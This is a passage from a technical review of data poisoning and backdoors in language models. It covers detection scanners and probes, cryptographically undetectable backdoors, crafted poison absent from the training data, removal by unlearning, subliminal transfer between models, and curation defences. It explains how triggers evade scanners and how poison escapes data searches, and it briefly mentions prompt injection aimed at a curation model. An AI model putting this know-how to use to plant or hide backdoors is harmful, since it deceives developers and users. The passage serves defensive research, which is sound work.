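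The belief manipulation tested by Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of payload and the same measure as the brand preferences, also without a trigger, but it survived both fine-tuning and DPO in models of up to 7 billion parameters. The two results may differ less than they seem to, because the brand preferences' remaining +2.6 points could count as persistence under the looser definition. The belief manipulation also used more varied poison, covering 100 comparisons with 40 questions each rather than one comparison per model. A model that sees the same 40 texts thousands of times may partly memorise them instead of learning a general preference, and memorised wording might not carry over to a chat.

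None of these differences fully explains why model size had opposite effects. Larger agents ran the command more often after post-training, while larger models kept less of the brand preference. Larger models may be better both at remembering a rare association and at learning new conversational habits from the same fine-tuning data. If so, backdoors would become more durable as models grow, and planted opinions less durable. Researchers could test this by planting both payloads in the same models, with equally varied poison and identical post-training, and measuring how often the command runs on a single try.

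## Finding and removing poison after training

A backdoor that survives training on clean data will usually also go undetected in tests on clean inputs, because neither includes the trigger. A developer who tests only inputs without the trigger will see the same results with or without the backdoor, no matter how many inputs they try.

Trying possible triggers one by one is impractical unless they are very short. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which many language models exceed, allows about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take about a billion years. The trigger also may not be a single string. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks triggered by a set of short strings spread over a conversation, or by fine-tuning the model.

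The search is easier than these numbers suggest, because a rough guess at the trigger often works. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested random fragments of a five-token trigger on models they had backdoored. In a model with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter model responded often to fragments of three or more tokens, while fragments worked less well on a third model. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the original trigger could also set off a backdoor. An attacker could prevent this by adding examples to the poison that pair near-miss triggers with normal answers, but an outsider would have to get those examples into the training data too.

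### Working backwards to the trigger

The largest public effort to detect backdoors was TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020 with detection and added removal in 2022. Its teams examined finished models because many organisations get their models from others and can't see the training data. The final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* by Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), describes two main approaches.

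Weight analysis means checking a model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models when the defender has other models to compare against. In large models, the backdoor changes too little of the model to stand out.

Trigger inversion works backwards from a suspicious output to an input that produces it. For an image classifier, the defender picks a possible target label *y*′ and looks for one small change δ that makes the model give that label to many different images:

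$$\min_{\delta}\ \sum_{x} \ell\big(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y'\big)+\lambda\|\delta\|$$

The second term keeps the change small, and λ sets the weight of that term. The defender repeats the search for every label. If one label needs a much smaller change than the others, such as a few pixels in a corner, the model may contain a backdoor. The same change has to work on all the images, unlike an adversarial example, which has to fool the model on only one.

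Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew. But it takes much more computation than weight analysis, and detectors built for images often failed on text.

The programme also found "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns from ordinary data. If most cows in the training images stand on grass, a classifier may treat grass as evidence of a cow. An attacker can exploit such a shortcut much like a planted trigger, so a working trigger doesn't prove that anyone poisoned the model. The distinction hardly matters to a developer who only wants a safe model, since both kinds of trojan need fixing.

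Trigger inversion is far harder for language models because they have no short list of labels to check, and the trigger could be an abstract idea or something earlier in the conversation. Reese and colleagues conclude that traditional detection is obsolete and computationally infeasible for such models. But less than two weeks after their report, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of the search.

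### A scanner for language models

The Microsoft scanner exploits the tendency of backdoored models to memorise their poison. It needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger or the payload, and it works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue, using 510 different settings for choosing the next token. Backdoored models often reproduce whole poisoned examples, including the trigger.
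2. It collects the fragments that recur most often in this output.
3. It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and scores its effect on the model.
4. It takes the ten best-scoring fragments and compares the model's answers with and without each one. If a fragment changes the answers enough, the scanner flags the model.

The score in the third step adds up three measurements, each with its own weight:

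$$L(x)=w_1L_{\text{attention}}(x)+w_2L_{\text{entropy}}(x)+w_3L_{\text{divergence}}(x)$$

A low total makes *x* a likely trigger. The first term is low when the model attends little to the fragment while processing the question, as if it were handling the two separately. The second is low when the model predicts its next words with unusually high confidence. The third is low when the answer it would normally give becomes unlikely.

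The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that had learned to repeat a fixed hostile phrase, and flagged none of the 13 clean models. The harder test used models that write insecure code when the trigger is present. The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six models, although one of these triggers didn't resemble the real one.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low rate of false alarms. If the true rate were 20%, all 13 would pass about one time in twenty. Even if the rate were only 1%, in a repository of 10,000 models where 10 contain a backdoor, the scanner would catch about nine of the 10 but also flag about 100 clean models. Someone would have to check each alarm by hand.

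The results also come from models that learned the backdoor in fine-tuning, from concentrated poison in the same format that the scanner uses to extract it. A model might retain much less from a few hundred poisoned web pages scattered through its pretraining data, especially after post-training. Bullwinkel and colleagues didn't test that case, which matters most for an outsider's attack. They also note that they mainly studied fixed triggers.

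*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) ran the released scanner on 30 models, including 18 in which a particular task, rather than a string, triggers biased content. The scanner flagged none of the 18, and their median detection score was slightly lower than that of the clean models. However, it extracted fragments of the biased content from all 18, so a person reading the output might have noticed a problem that the score did not reflect. The scanner detected two of the four control models with ordinary triggers.

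### Reading activations and comparing models

A defender can also look at a model's activations, the numbers that it computes internally while processing an input. A linear probe reduces them to a single score:

$$s(x)=w\cdot h(x)$$

Here *h*(*x*) is the list of activations and *w* is a direction the defender chooses, for example the average difference between the activations for two contrasting sets of sentences. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, such probes recognised when sleeper agents were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered input scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. The probes worked even when the contrasting sentences were generic and unrelated to the trigger.

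But the probe can only react to a trigger that is in the input. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes the same limit for another internal sign. Backdoored models focus their attention on the trigger, but only when the input contains it. Probes are therefore better suited to monitoring a model in use than to showing that it is clean before release. A monitor could stop the payload the first time an attacker uses the trigger, which may be enough.

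A probe can also miss a backdoor by testing for the wrong feature. Gaperon-8B, a language model, switches from English to French after a nine-token Latin phrase planted during pretraining. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), probes for language still classified the triggered input as English through most of the later layers, so a defender looking for French in those layers would have missed the backdoor.

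Comparing a suspect model with a similar one can make weak evidence easier to see. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about a fictional series. Only one of 512 texts that the model wrote freely was related to the backdoor, so reading random samples would probably have missed it. That text stood out when the researchers ranked all of them by how differently the suspect model and a matched model processed them. It wouldn't have triggered the backdoor, but an investigator could have used it to decide where to look.

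### Backdoors that nobody can detect

Some backdoors are provably impossible to detect, if certain problems in cryptography are as hard as experts believe. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan classifier. The company wants a way to get any application approved by changing a few minor details, without the bank finding out.

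Let *h* be a classifier from honest training and *h̃* one from the dishonest company. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *A* gives nearly the same results on both:

$$\big|\Pr[A(h)=1]-\Pr[A(\tilde h)=1]\big|\le \text{negl}(n)$$

The right-hand side shrinks faster than one over any polynomial in *n* as *n* grows, where *n* is the security parameter, roughly the length of the secret key. A test is "efficient" if its running time grows no faster than a polynomial in *n*.

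The first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. Someone with a secret key can sign a message so that anyone can check the signature but nobody else can forge one. The company adds a signature check to the classifier:

$$\tilde h(x)=\begin{cases}-h(x) & \text{if } x \text{ contains a valid signature}\\ h(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The two possible answers are 1 and −1, so a valid signature reverses the decision. The company can hide the signature in details such as the last digits of the loan amount. Finding an input on which the two classifiers differ requires forging a signature, so it is infeasible if forging is. This guarantee applies to a bank that can query the classifier but not inspect its weights.

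The second construction stays undetectable even if the bank sees the weights and the training data. It applies to random Fourier features, a method that draws random numbers to define the features and then fits a simple classifier on top. The company trains on the real data as the method prescribes, but replaces the random numbers with ones that only look random and contain a hidden pattern. Telling them from real random numbers would require solving Continuous Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers believe is infeasible to solve. Goldwasser and colleagues prove a similar result for networks with one hidden layer, assuming that another problem, sparse principal component analysis, is hard. They don't prove it for the deep networks behind language models.

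Both constructions need a malicious trainer, because an outsider who posts web pages can't insert a signature check into the network or choose the random numbers that training starts from. Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through data poisoning would probably be detectable.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) has since proved a related limit on poisoning. Every backdoor contains a rule that decides whether an input counts as a trigger. If the attacker can teach the model this rule with *m* labelled examples, a defender with *m* such examples can run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule too hard for the defender to learn is therefore also too hard for the model, and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attacker and the defender both succeeded as they got more examples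 of an easy secret rule, but neither did better than chance when the rule was cryptographically hard.

The proof is less useful to defenders than it seems. It assumes that they already have labelled examples of triggers, which they usually lack. It concerns reconstructing the rule, not detecting or removing the backdoor. It also doesn't cover poison whose text the attacker has optimised, only poison made by labelling ordinary inputs.

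### Poison that doesn't contain the behaviour

Optimised poison can also defeat a search of the training data. A developer who notices a model giving a strange response would naturally search the data for it. In *Winter Soldier* (2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues pretrained language models from scratch on data that included texts they had crafted, and the models learned secret responses to secret prompts. Neither the prompts nor the responses appeared anywhere in the training data, so the developer's search would have found nothing.

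The formula used earlier for forgetting shows how a text can teach something it doesn't contain. If $G_s$ is the gradient of the loss on the secret and $G_p$ the gradient of the loss on a poisoned text, one small training step on that text changes the loss on the secret by about

$$-\eta\,G_s\cdot G_p$$

A positive product makes the secret response more likely. This only requires the two texts to have gradients that point in similar directions, so they don't need to share any words. An attacker can therefore start with a text and keep adjusting it until training on it has the desired effect.

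The technique needed less than 0.005% of the training tokens to be poison, and it didn't lower the models' benchmark scores. Bouaziz and colleagues present it partly as a way to protect a dataset. The dataset's owner can test another model with the secret prompts, and if it gives the secret responses, it almost certainly trained on the data. The probability of such a match by chance was below 10⁻⁵⁵.

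An attacker would find this harder than writing ordinary poison. Calculating gradients requires access to a model's weights, so someone targeting a closed model would have to use a surrogate. The crafted texts might also look odd enough for a filter to remove.

Tracing influence would be a better way than searching for words to find poison that doesn't resemble the output it causes. Influence functions estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output, whether or not the two look alike. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses them to find poison when the defender doesn't have a full list of it. Doing this for trillions of tokens would take a great deal of computation.

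### Removing a backdoor

A developer who has found a backdoor, or only suspects one, has four main remedies.

| Remedy | What the developer needs to know | Cost | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further fine-tuning | Nothing, though knowing the trigger helps a lot | Small | The backdoor stays, or returns later |
| Machine unlearning | At least some of the poisoned examples | Usually far less than retraining | Some of the effect remains, or accuracy falls |
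| Editing weights or activations | Which parts of the model carry the backdoor | Little computation, but a lot of analysis | Some of the effect remains, or other abilities suffer |
| Retraining without the poison | Nearly all of the poisoned examples | Up to the full cost of the original training | Poison that nobody identified plants the backdoor again |

#### Fine-tuning and unlearning

Fine-tuning works best when the developer knows the trigger and can train the model to behave normally when it appears. This quickly removed the backdoor in the logistic classifier. A scanner that recovers even a rough version of the trigger can therefore greatly reduce the fine-tuning needed to remove a backdoor.

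When the trigger is unknown, ordinary fine-tuning has removed some backdoors but not others, as attempts to replicate *Sleeper Agents* showed. Latent adversarial training is meant to remove them more reliably. It involves perturbing the model's activations until the model misbehaves, then training it not to. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that a targeted version of this method improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

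Machine unlearning methods are meant to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain examples. Developers first wanted them for privacy, to honour requests to delete personal data without retraining. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks* (2024), Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether the methods could also remove poison. They trained models on a mix of clean and poisoned data, applied the methods and compared the results with models trained only on the clean data. The methods showed some promise but left effects of the poison behind, and the researchers concluded that unlearning offers limited benefit over retraining.

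Later work mostly agrees, but *MUBox* (2025) found that the results vary greatly with the type of poisoning. It gave several unlearning methods a full list of the poisoned images in an image classifier's training set. One method kept the classifier accurate when unlearning 2,500 mislabelled images but not when unlearning 5,000.

#### When the developer finds only some of the poison

In practice a developer will rarely have a full list. Suppose the attacker planted *k* poisoned documents, the developer finds and deletes a share γ of them, and the model then trains again on the rest. The number left is

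$$(1-\gamma)\,k$$

In the gibberish experiment by Souly and colleagues, 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor, but 100 were not. To get down to 100, a developer would need to find 80% of the poisoned documents if the attacker had planted 500, and 98% if the attacker had planted 5,000. An attacker who plants extra documents can therefore make retraining fail even after a thorough search.

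Experiments on smaller models show the same problem. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, attackers had tampered with 1% of the training data, and retraining failed to remove the effect even when the developer had identified 80% of the tampered examples. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) notes that existing unlearning methods also get worse quickly when less than 80% of the data to be removed has been identified.

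One unlearning method, Selective Synaptic Dampening, did much better than retraining. It shrinks the weights that matter far more for the identified poison than for the rest of the data. It removed a BadNets backdoor from an image classifier when the developer knew only 10% of the poison. This probably works because every poisoned image contains the same trigger, so the weights that respond to it in the known images also respond to it in the others. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved the method and cut the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%.

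The BadNets result makes unlearning look more useful than Pawelczyk and colleagues suggest, at least for simple triggers. Unlearning would probably help less with a false belief, because the model stores it in weights that it also uses for true facts about the same subject.

#### Editing the model directly

A developer can also edit the part of the model that carries the backdoor, without going back to the training data. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch to French or German after a fixed trigger. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into simpler features. Some features detected the trigger almost perfectly, but disabling one of them didn't necessarily prevent the change of language. Disabling certain other features did suppress it. A developer who finds where the model detects the trigger may still have to find the part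 that controls the response.

The TrojAI teams reduced the effect of many backdoors but couldn't guarantee that a model was free of them. Reese and colleagues say that removing backdoors completely without harming a model's normal performance is an unsolved scientific problem.

#### Is removal impossible?

A developer who has a complete list of the poison, the rest of the training data and enough money can always remove the poison's influence by retraining the model without it. *Hard to Forget*, by Marchant, Rubinstein and Alfeld, notes that retraining without a person's data fully removes that data's influence, and the same is true of poison. If the poison entered during post-training, the developer can go back to the pretrained model and repeat only the later stages, which costs far less.

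Defenders can sometimes disable an undetectable backdoor without finding it. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the signature backdoor survives further training by gradient descent, but they also describe a defense that adds random noise to each input. Noise larger than the attacker's change to the input can destroy the hidden signature. However, an attacker who knows how much noise to expect can make a bigger change, and too much noise makes the classifier useless.

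Developers have no inexpensive method that reliably removes a backdoor when they know neither the trigger nor the poison, and no good way to check whether an attempt worked. If they know the trigger, they can test whether it still works, but otherwise they can see only that the model passes tests it would have passed with the backdoor intact. A payload can also disappear for a while and come back, as happened with the backdoor that returned after training on pirate speech.

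### How poison reaches other models

Repairing one model doesn't repair others that were trained on the same data or built from its weights. Poison spreads most simply through archived snapshots, since every developer who trains on a poisoned copy of Wikipedia gets the same poison, even years later. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the data, as it did in attacks that made models produce gibberish, mixing an old snapshot into a much larger dataset won't weaken the effect much. A publisher can release a corrected snapshot but can't recall the copies developers have already downloaded.

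Fine-tuned copies of a poisoned model start with its poisoned weights. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that the high cost of training encourages developers to share models, so one compromised model can affect many users. How much of the backdoor a copy keeps depends on its later training and on how strong the backdoor was initially, as in the coding agents that Zhan and colleagues tested. Comparing the copy with its base model won't reveal the backdoor, because both contain it.

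A developer may also train a new model, the student, on text written by a poisoned one, the teacher. If the teacher has learned a false claim, it will repeat it in that text, and the student can learn it like any other text. A backdoor should be harder to pass on, because the teacher produces the payload only when its prompt contains the trigger. If the developer's prompts don't contain the trigger, the text should look clean, but experiments on subliminal learning show that clean-looking text can still be harmful.

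#### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model to love a certain animal and then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a student model on the rest. The student often came to prefer the same animal. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes one student, trained only on numbers from a teacher told to love cats, that enthusiastically chose cats when asked for its favourite animal.

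Cloud and colleagues found that a student model trained on a teacher model's numbers picked up the teacher's preference when both came from the same base model, but not, for example, when they trained a Qwen model on numbers from GPT-4.1. Their explanation is that two models with the same starting weights respond to training in similar ways. When the student learns to imitate the teacher's numbers, its weights move in roughly the same direction as the teacher's did when the teacher acquired the preference.

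A backdoor can pass from one model to another in the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. They then trained a student from the same base model on number sequences generated by the teacher, which contained no names and no French. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with women's names and on none with men's names. It also did so on 20.2% of prompts with women's names that the teacher hadn't been fine-tuned on.

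This is much weaker than the original backdoor, and the set-up made it easier to pass on. In the version with a fine-tuned teacher, the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the 32 most likely tokens at each position, which carry far more information than the output numbers alone. A developer has these probabilities when copying its own model, but usually not when collecting text from someone else's. The teacher's backdoor also came from direct fine-tuning. Nobody appears to have traced an outsider's poison from the web into one model and then through that model's output into another.

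#### Does the student need the same base model?

Several studies in 2026 found that subliminal learning can cross between different models, though the effect is much smaller. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) used Pythia and OLMo, two families of small open models whose developers released many versions that differ in known ways. The researchers trained students on number sequences under many different settings. The table gives the share of students that favoured the teacher's animal more than any comparison student did, and the median rise in preference among those students.

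| Teacher and student | Students above every comparison student | Median rise among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Pythia, same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Pythia, different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Same OLMo model | 86% | 9.6 |
| OLMo, different starting weights and training data | 37% | 2.5 |
| One Pythia, one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

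A shared base model is therefore not necessary, but most students without one learned little or nothing. The last column makes the weaker cases look better than they are, because it leaves out every student that didn't beat the comparison group.

Results for larger models are mixed. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) trained two students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favoured cats. The Qwen student named cats as its favourite in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. A Llama student named cats in a few percent, up from none of 1,000 answers before training. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that preferences for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. The results may differ because the second study's students probably trained on much less data, or because the effect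 depends on the pair of models.

Subliminal learning can be fragile even within one model family. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all the student's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on. It also depended on the instructions that come before a conversation. A student's preference for wolves reached 50.4% with the same instructions as in training but only about 13% with none, close to the 8.9% it started from. Tang and colleagues later saw the effect in a small Pythia model with all the weights trained, so Nief and colleagues went too far in concluding that it is an artefact of LoRA.

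Ordinary prose may be a more serious route than numbers for passing preferences between unrelated models. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work in which preferences passed between model families through natural-language text. Prose can hint at a preference in ways that any reader or model could pick up, so the transfer doesn't rely on shared weights. Developers are also far more likely to train on generated prose than on lists of numbers.

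Filtering generated text for the payload is therefore not enough, particularly when a developer uses one of its models to train another from the same base. Checking the student model may work better. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) identifies a hidden preference from how training changed the student's weights, without access to the training text. A developer who still has the base model could compare its weights with the student's before releasing the student, although a backdoor with an unknown trigger would probably be harder to recognise than a preference for owls.

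## Preventing poisoning and limiting its damage

Removing poison from a finished model is expensive and unreliable, so developers have good reason to keep it out. They can do this while collecting data, curating it and training the model. After release, they can still limit what a poisoned model can do.

### Collecting data

#### Hashes for listed images

Checking cryptographic hashes stops split-view poisoning, because the downloader discards any file whose hash doesn't match the one the publisher recorded. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different image with the same hash, so the protection is close to perfect for images that were clean when the publisher hashed them.

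A strict hash check also discards harmless images, because even a harmless change to an image changes its hash. Carlini and colleagues compared the original 2018 download of CC-3M with one from 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the originals. A strict check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of them probably harmless, since websites often resize, crop or recompress their pictures.

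Perceptual hashes give similar-looking images similar fingerprints, so a resized image still matches the original. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's. A publisher could avoid the whole problem by distributing the images itself, if it can afford the storage and has the right to share them.

#### Snapshots that are harder to time

Wikipedia could make frontrunning harder by copying its articles in random order. The attacker would then have to keep a malicious edit in place for the whole snapshot. Carlini and colleagues estimate that editors take 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism. With a snapshot spread over 24 hours, the share of articles protected would be

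$$1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 90\%$$

It is fairer to compare the remaining 10% with the 32% of undone changes that had stood for more than an hour than with the 6.5% success rate calculated for the present attack, because that calculation assumed bad luck for the attacker at both ends. The comparison with 32% suggests that random order would cut the risk by about two thirds. This would require very little of Wikipedia, but an attacker could weaken the protection by repeatedly restoring the edit from new accounts.

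Wikipedia could also hold each snapshot back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted moderators make in the meantime. Among malicious edits that editors eventually undo, about half last more than five minutes but only a tenth last more than a day. The delay would therefore remove about four fifths of those that last more than five minutes. Wikipedia should ignore other edits made during the delay, because an attacker could use them to delete accurate text. The snapshot would be a day old when released, and moderators would have more work. Neither measure helps against a false claim that nobody notices, and both work less well for rarely edited articles and languages with few editors.

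#### Separate treatment of comments

Graf and colleagues suggest stopping poison in comments on other people's pages by removing comments before extracting the text, or by filtering them separately from the article. With separate filtering, a comment would not pass just because the article above it is good. Removing all comments would also remove useful material, such as corrections and answers to technical questions. It would remove almost all the text from forums, where users write the whole page.

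Another suggested defense is to compare two crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier. This works only for pages with an earlier copy, which many crawled pages lack.

Website owners can help prevent poisoning by requiring accounts, limiting how fast people can post, and moderating comments. WordPress appears on about 79% of the pages where Graf and colleagues found forms that accept comments without an account, so a change to its default settings could close many of these forms. The researchers propose these measures but don't test them.

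#### Records of where data came from

A record of where and when the developer collected each document makes the damage from an attack easier to repair, though it doesn't stop the attack. A developer who finds one poisoned page can use the record to check or delete everything from the same domain or account. Searching by source can also find poison that shares no wording with the first page, which matters because retraining can fail if too much poison remains. The main burden is keeping the record attached to each document through every later step, including any rewriting by another model.

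Pages on the open web have no trusted original to compare them with. Carlini and colleagues mention relying on consensus instead, for example by accepting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites. This would stop someone who buys a few domains, but probably not someone whose software posts the same claim on thousands of other people's pages. It would also discard accurate information that appears on only one site.

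### Curating data

#### Filters for unusual examples

An anomaly filter removes examples that look unlike the rest, such as long runs of random characters. False alarms matter less in filtering than in scanning finished models, because nobody has to check each one by hand. Suppose a training set contains 10 billion documents, of which 1,000 are poisoned, and a filter removes 99% of the poisoned documents and 1% of the clean ones. It would delete about 100 million clean documents to remove 990 poisoned ones. That may be acceptable, since developers already discard most web pages for other reasons.

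*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* argues that filters must find almost all the poison in training data, because a small amount can be enough for an attack to work. Catching 99% of it is hard. The paper's own poison, for example, reads like ordinary documentation.

Filters also remove some kinds of clean documents more than others. Carlini and colleagues cite a warning that careless filtering can erase the experiences of marginalised people. A filter for unusual text would probably remove a larger share of writing in dialects and rare languages than of other text.

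#### Limits on each contributor

If an attack needs *n* examples and the developer accepts at most *m* from each contributor, the attacker needs about *n*/*m* identities. With a limit of ten documents per domain, planting 250 documents would take 25 domains. These would cost only $250 at $10 each, though buying 25 leaves more traces than buying one.

A limit on how much training data each source can contribute does little against poisoned comments, because an attacker can post one on each of thousands of websites. It would also exclude nearly all of Wikipedia unless the developer exempted it, and an exempt site is an attractive target. A limit is more useful for uploads and ratings, which an operator can tie to accounts, although attackers can buy accounts in bulk.

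#### Rewriting the training text

A developer can have a language model rewrite each example before training to try to remove the trigger or the harmful content. Halloran and Bhatt tested a version for fine-tuning data. For each example, their system finds similar texts in a collection of harmless ones and gives them to the rewriting model with an instruction to produce something safe. They prove that, under their assumptions, these texts make a harmless rewrite more likely, but they don't prove how much more likely.

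The table compares this method with rewriting without the added texts and with two earlier defences, CROW and CleanGen. CROW changes the training procedure so that the model's layers behave more consistently, and CleanGen replaces suspicious words while the model is answering. Success rates are averages over five backdoor designs and four models. The times cover rewriting, training and testing for one attack on an 8-billion-parameter model.

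| Defence | Attack success | Total time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74.6% | 4.7 minutes |
| Rewriting with harmless texts as a guide | 30.7% | 6.5 minutes |
| Rewriting without them | 40.2% | 5.3 minutes |
| CROW | 68.6% | 9.2 minutes |
| CleanGen | 49.0% | 33.7 minutes |

Guided rewriting did best on average, but the trigger still worked on nearly a third of prompts. The 51% improvement claimed in the abstract is relative to the average of earlier defences. The gain over CleanGen, the strongest of them, was 18 percentage points, and CleanGen did slightly better on one of the four models.

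Guided rewriting also helped against poison that has no trigger. Halloran and Bhatt fine-tuned the same models on 5,000 examples, 2% of them malicious, to weaken their safety training. On average, compliance with harmful requests rose from 13% to 69% without a defence, but only to 31% with guided rewriting. In a separate test on a clean dataset, fine-tuning on rewritten text didn't lower the models' average benchmark scores.

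These results come from fine-tuning sets, where poison is concentrated and the whole job takes minutes. When Graf and colleagues asked a model only to paraphrase web pages in high-quality English, most unnatural strings disappeared, but about two thirds of the planted claims survived. Paraphrasing changes a text's wording but keeps its meaning, so it preserves false claims in ordinary prose just as it preserves true ones. A trigger made of ordinary text, such as a company's name in a file path, would probably also survive more often than a rare string.

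Rewriting can also turn one kind of poison into another. Graf and colleagues planted harmful answers with a secret trigger. After rewriting, the trigger rarely survived, but the harmful content survived in 70% of documents. Without the trigger, those documents might teach a model to comply with harmful requests from anyone. That behavior would at least be easier to notice, and ordinary safety training directly counters it.

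Attackers can also target the rewriting model, for example by putting instructions to it in a web page. This would be prompt injection against the curation pipeline.

### Training with a guarantee

All these measures might fail against an attacker who finds a way around them. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, proposed a defence with a provable limit on what a given number of poisoned examples can do, however cleverly someone designs them. It works by splitting the data and taking a vote:

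1. A hash function assigns each training example to one of *k* groups. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding other examples can't move it.
2. The developer trains a separate model on each group.
3. When an input arrives, every model votes, and the answer with the most votes wins.

An inserted example lands in one group and can affect only one model. The proof assumes the worst, that a single poisoned example gives the attacker complete control of that model's vote. Taking a vote from the leading answer and giving it to the runner-up narrows the gap by two. If the leader has $n_1$ votes and the runner-up $n_2$, and ties go to the leader, the result withstands

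$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{n_1-n_2}{2}\right\rfloor$$

inserted examples. Suppose there are 250 models, with 160 votes for the leader, 70 for the runner-up and 20 for other answers. Then *r* is 45, because 45 insertions can at most produce a tie at 115 votes each. If ties go to the runner-up, the guarantee covers only 44. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and inserting another, which may affect two groups, so in either case the guarantee covers 22 alterations.

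The developer can calculate this without clean data. If the vote is 160 to 70 and at most 44 of the training examples are inserted poison, the vote would have produced the same answer without them. That answer may still be wrong for reasons other than the poison.

Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The guarantee covered only nine inserted examples on CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, and 20 on German traffic signs. The method works best on tasks that a model can learn from few examples, because each model is trained on only a small part of the data. If the attacker can change labels but not images, every model can safely learn from all the images without their labels, which raised the guarantee on CIFAR-10 to more than 300 changed labels.

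The same argument covers backdoors. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the vote also protects inputs that contain a trigger, as long as the trigger wouldn't fool models trained on clean data. The developer doesn't need to know the trigger, because the vote's margin on that input determines the protection.

#### Why this doesn't scale to large language models

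With 250 models, the guarantee covers at most 125 inserted examples, even if the vote is unanimous. The gibberish backdoor took 250 documents, and guaranteeing an answer against that many would require at least 500 models in complete agreement. Splitting 10 trillion tokens among 500 models would leave 20 billion for each, not much more than the 12 billion used for the smallest model in the gibberish experiment. Each would be much weaker than a single model trained on all the data.

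A more sophisticated method may not help much. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that if a task takes *n* clean examples to learn, a training set of *N* examples can tolerate poison only in proportion to *N*/*n*. If the conjecture is true, splitting and voting with the most data-efficient learning method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Developers of large language models use nearly all the good data they can get, so *N*/*n* is close to one for abilities that need most of that data.

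Generated text creates another problem because a language model chooses each token based on the ones before it, as Ghitu and Wicker (2026) point out in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*. A guarantee for the tenth token therefore holds only if the first nine stay the same. Voting on complete answers avoids this, but two models may give the same answer in different words and split the vote.

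They therefore distinguish a guarantee that no token changes from a guarantee that a particular harmful text won't appear. The second is often more useful, since most changes of wording are harmless. In a test with 20 models trained on preference data, plain voting guaranteed that about six tokens on average would stay unchanged with one poisoned example, and less than one with nine. The guarantee against a specified harmful answer covered 20–25 tokens with one poisoned example and 8–9 with nine.

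Ghitu and Wicker also fine-tuned 500 copies of a 1-billion-parameter model to choose the right software tool for a request, each on 100 of the 50,000 training examples. For the median test request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples to make the system choose a different tool. But the system chose correctly only 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning, and each answer took 150 seconds on one graphics processor instead of 0.3. Running the copies in parallel would restore the speed but require far more hardware. Training only the last three layers of each copy made the system about six times as fast, but accuracy fell to 54%, and the minimum number of examples an attacker would have to poison fell to 163 for the median request.

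The guarantee also covers only the fine-tuning data. All 500 copies start from the same pretrained model, so poison in the pretraining data could affect every vote.

Voting may still be useful without a guarantee. When the researchers poisoned 10% of a preference dataset, far too much for any guarantee, the attack succeeded up to 48.9% of the time on a single model but at most 5.7% on a group of 20 voting models. Each model in the group saw about a twentieth of the poisoned examples. If the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share, splitting the data weakens the attack even when every model sees some of the poison.

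#### What differential privacy bounds

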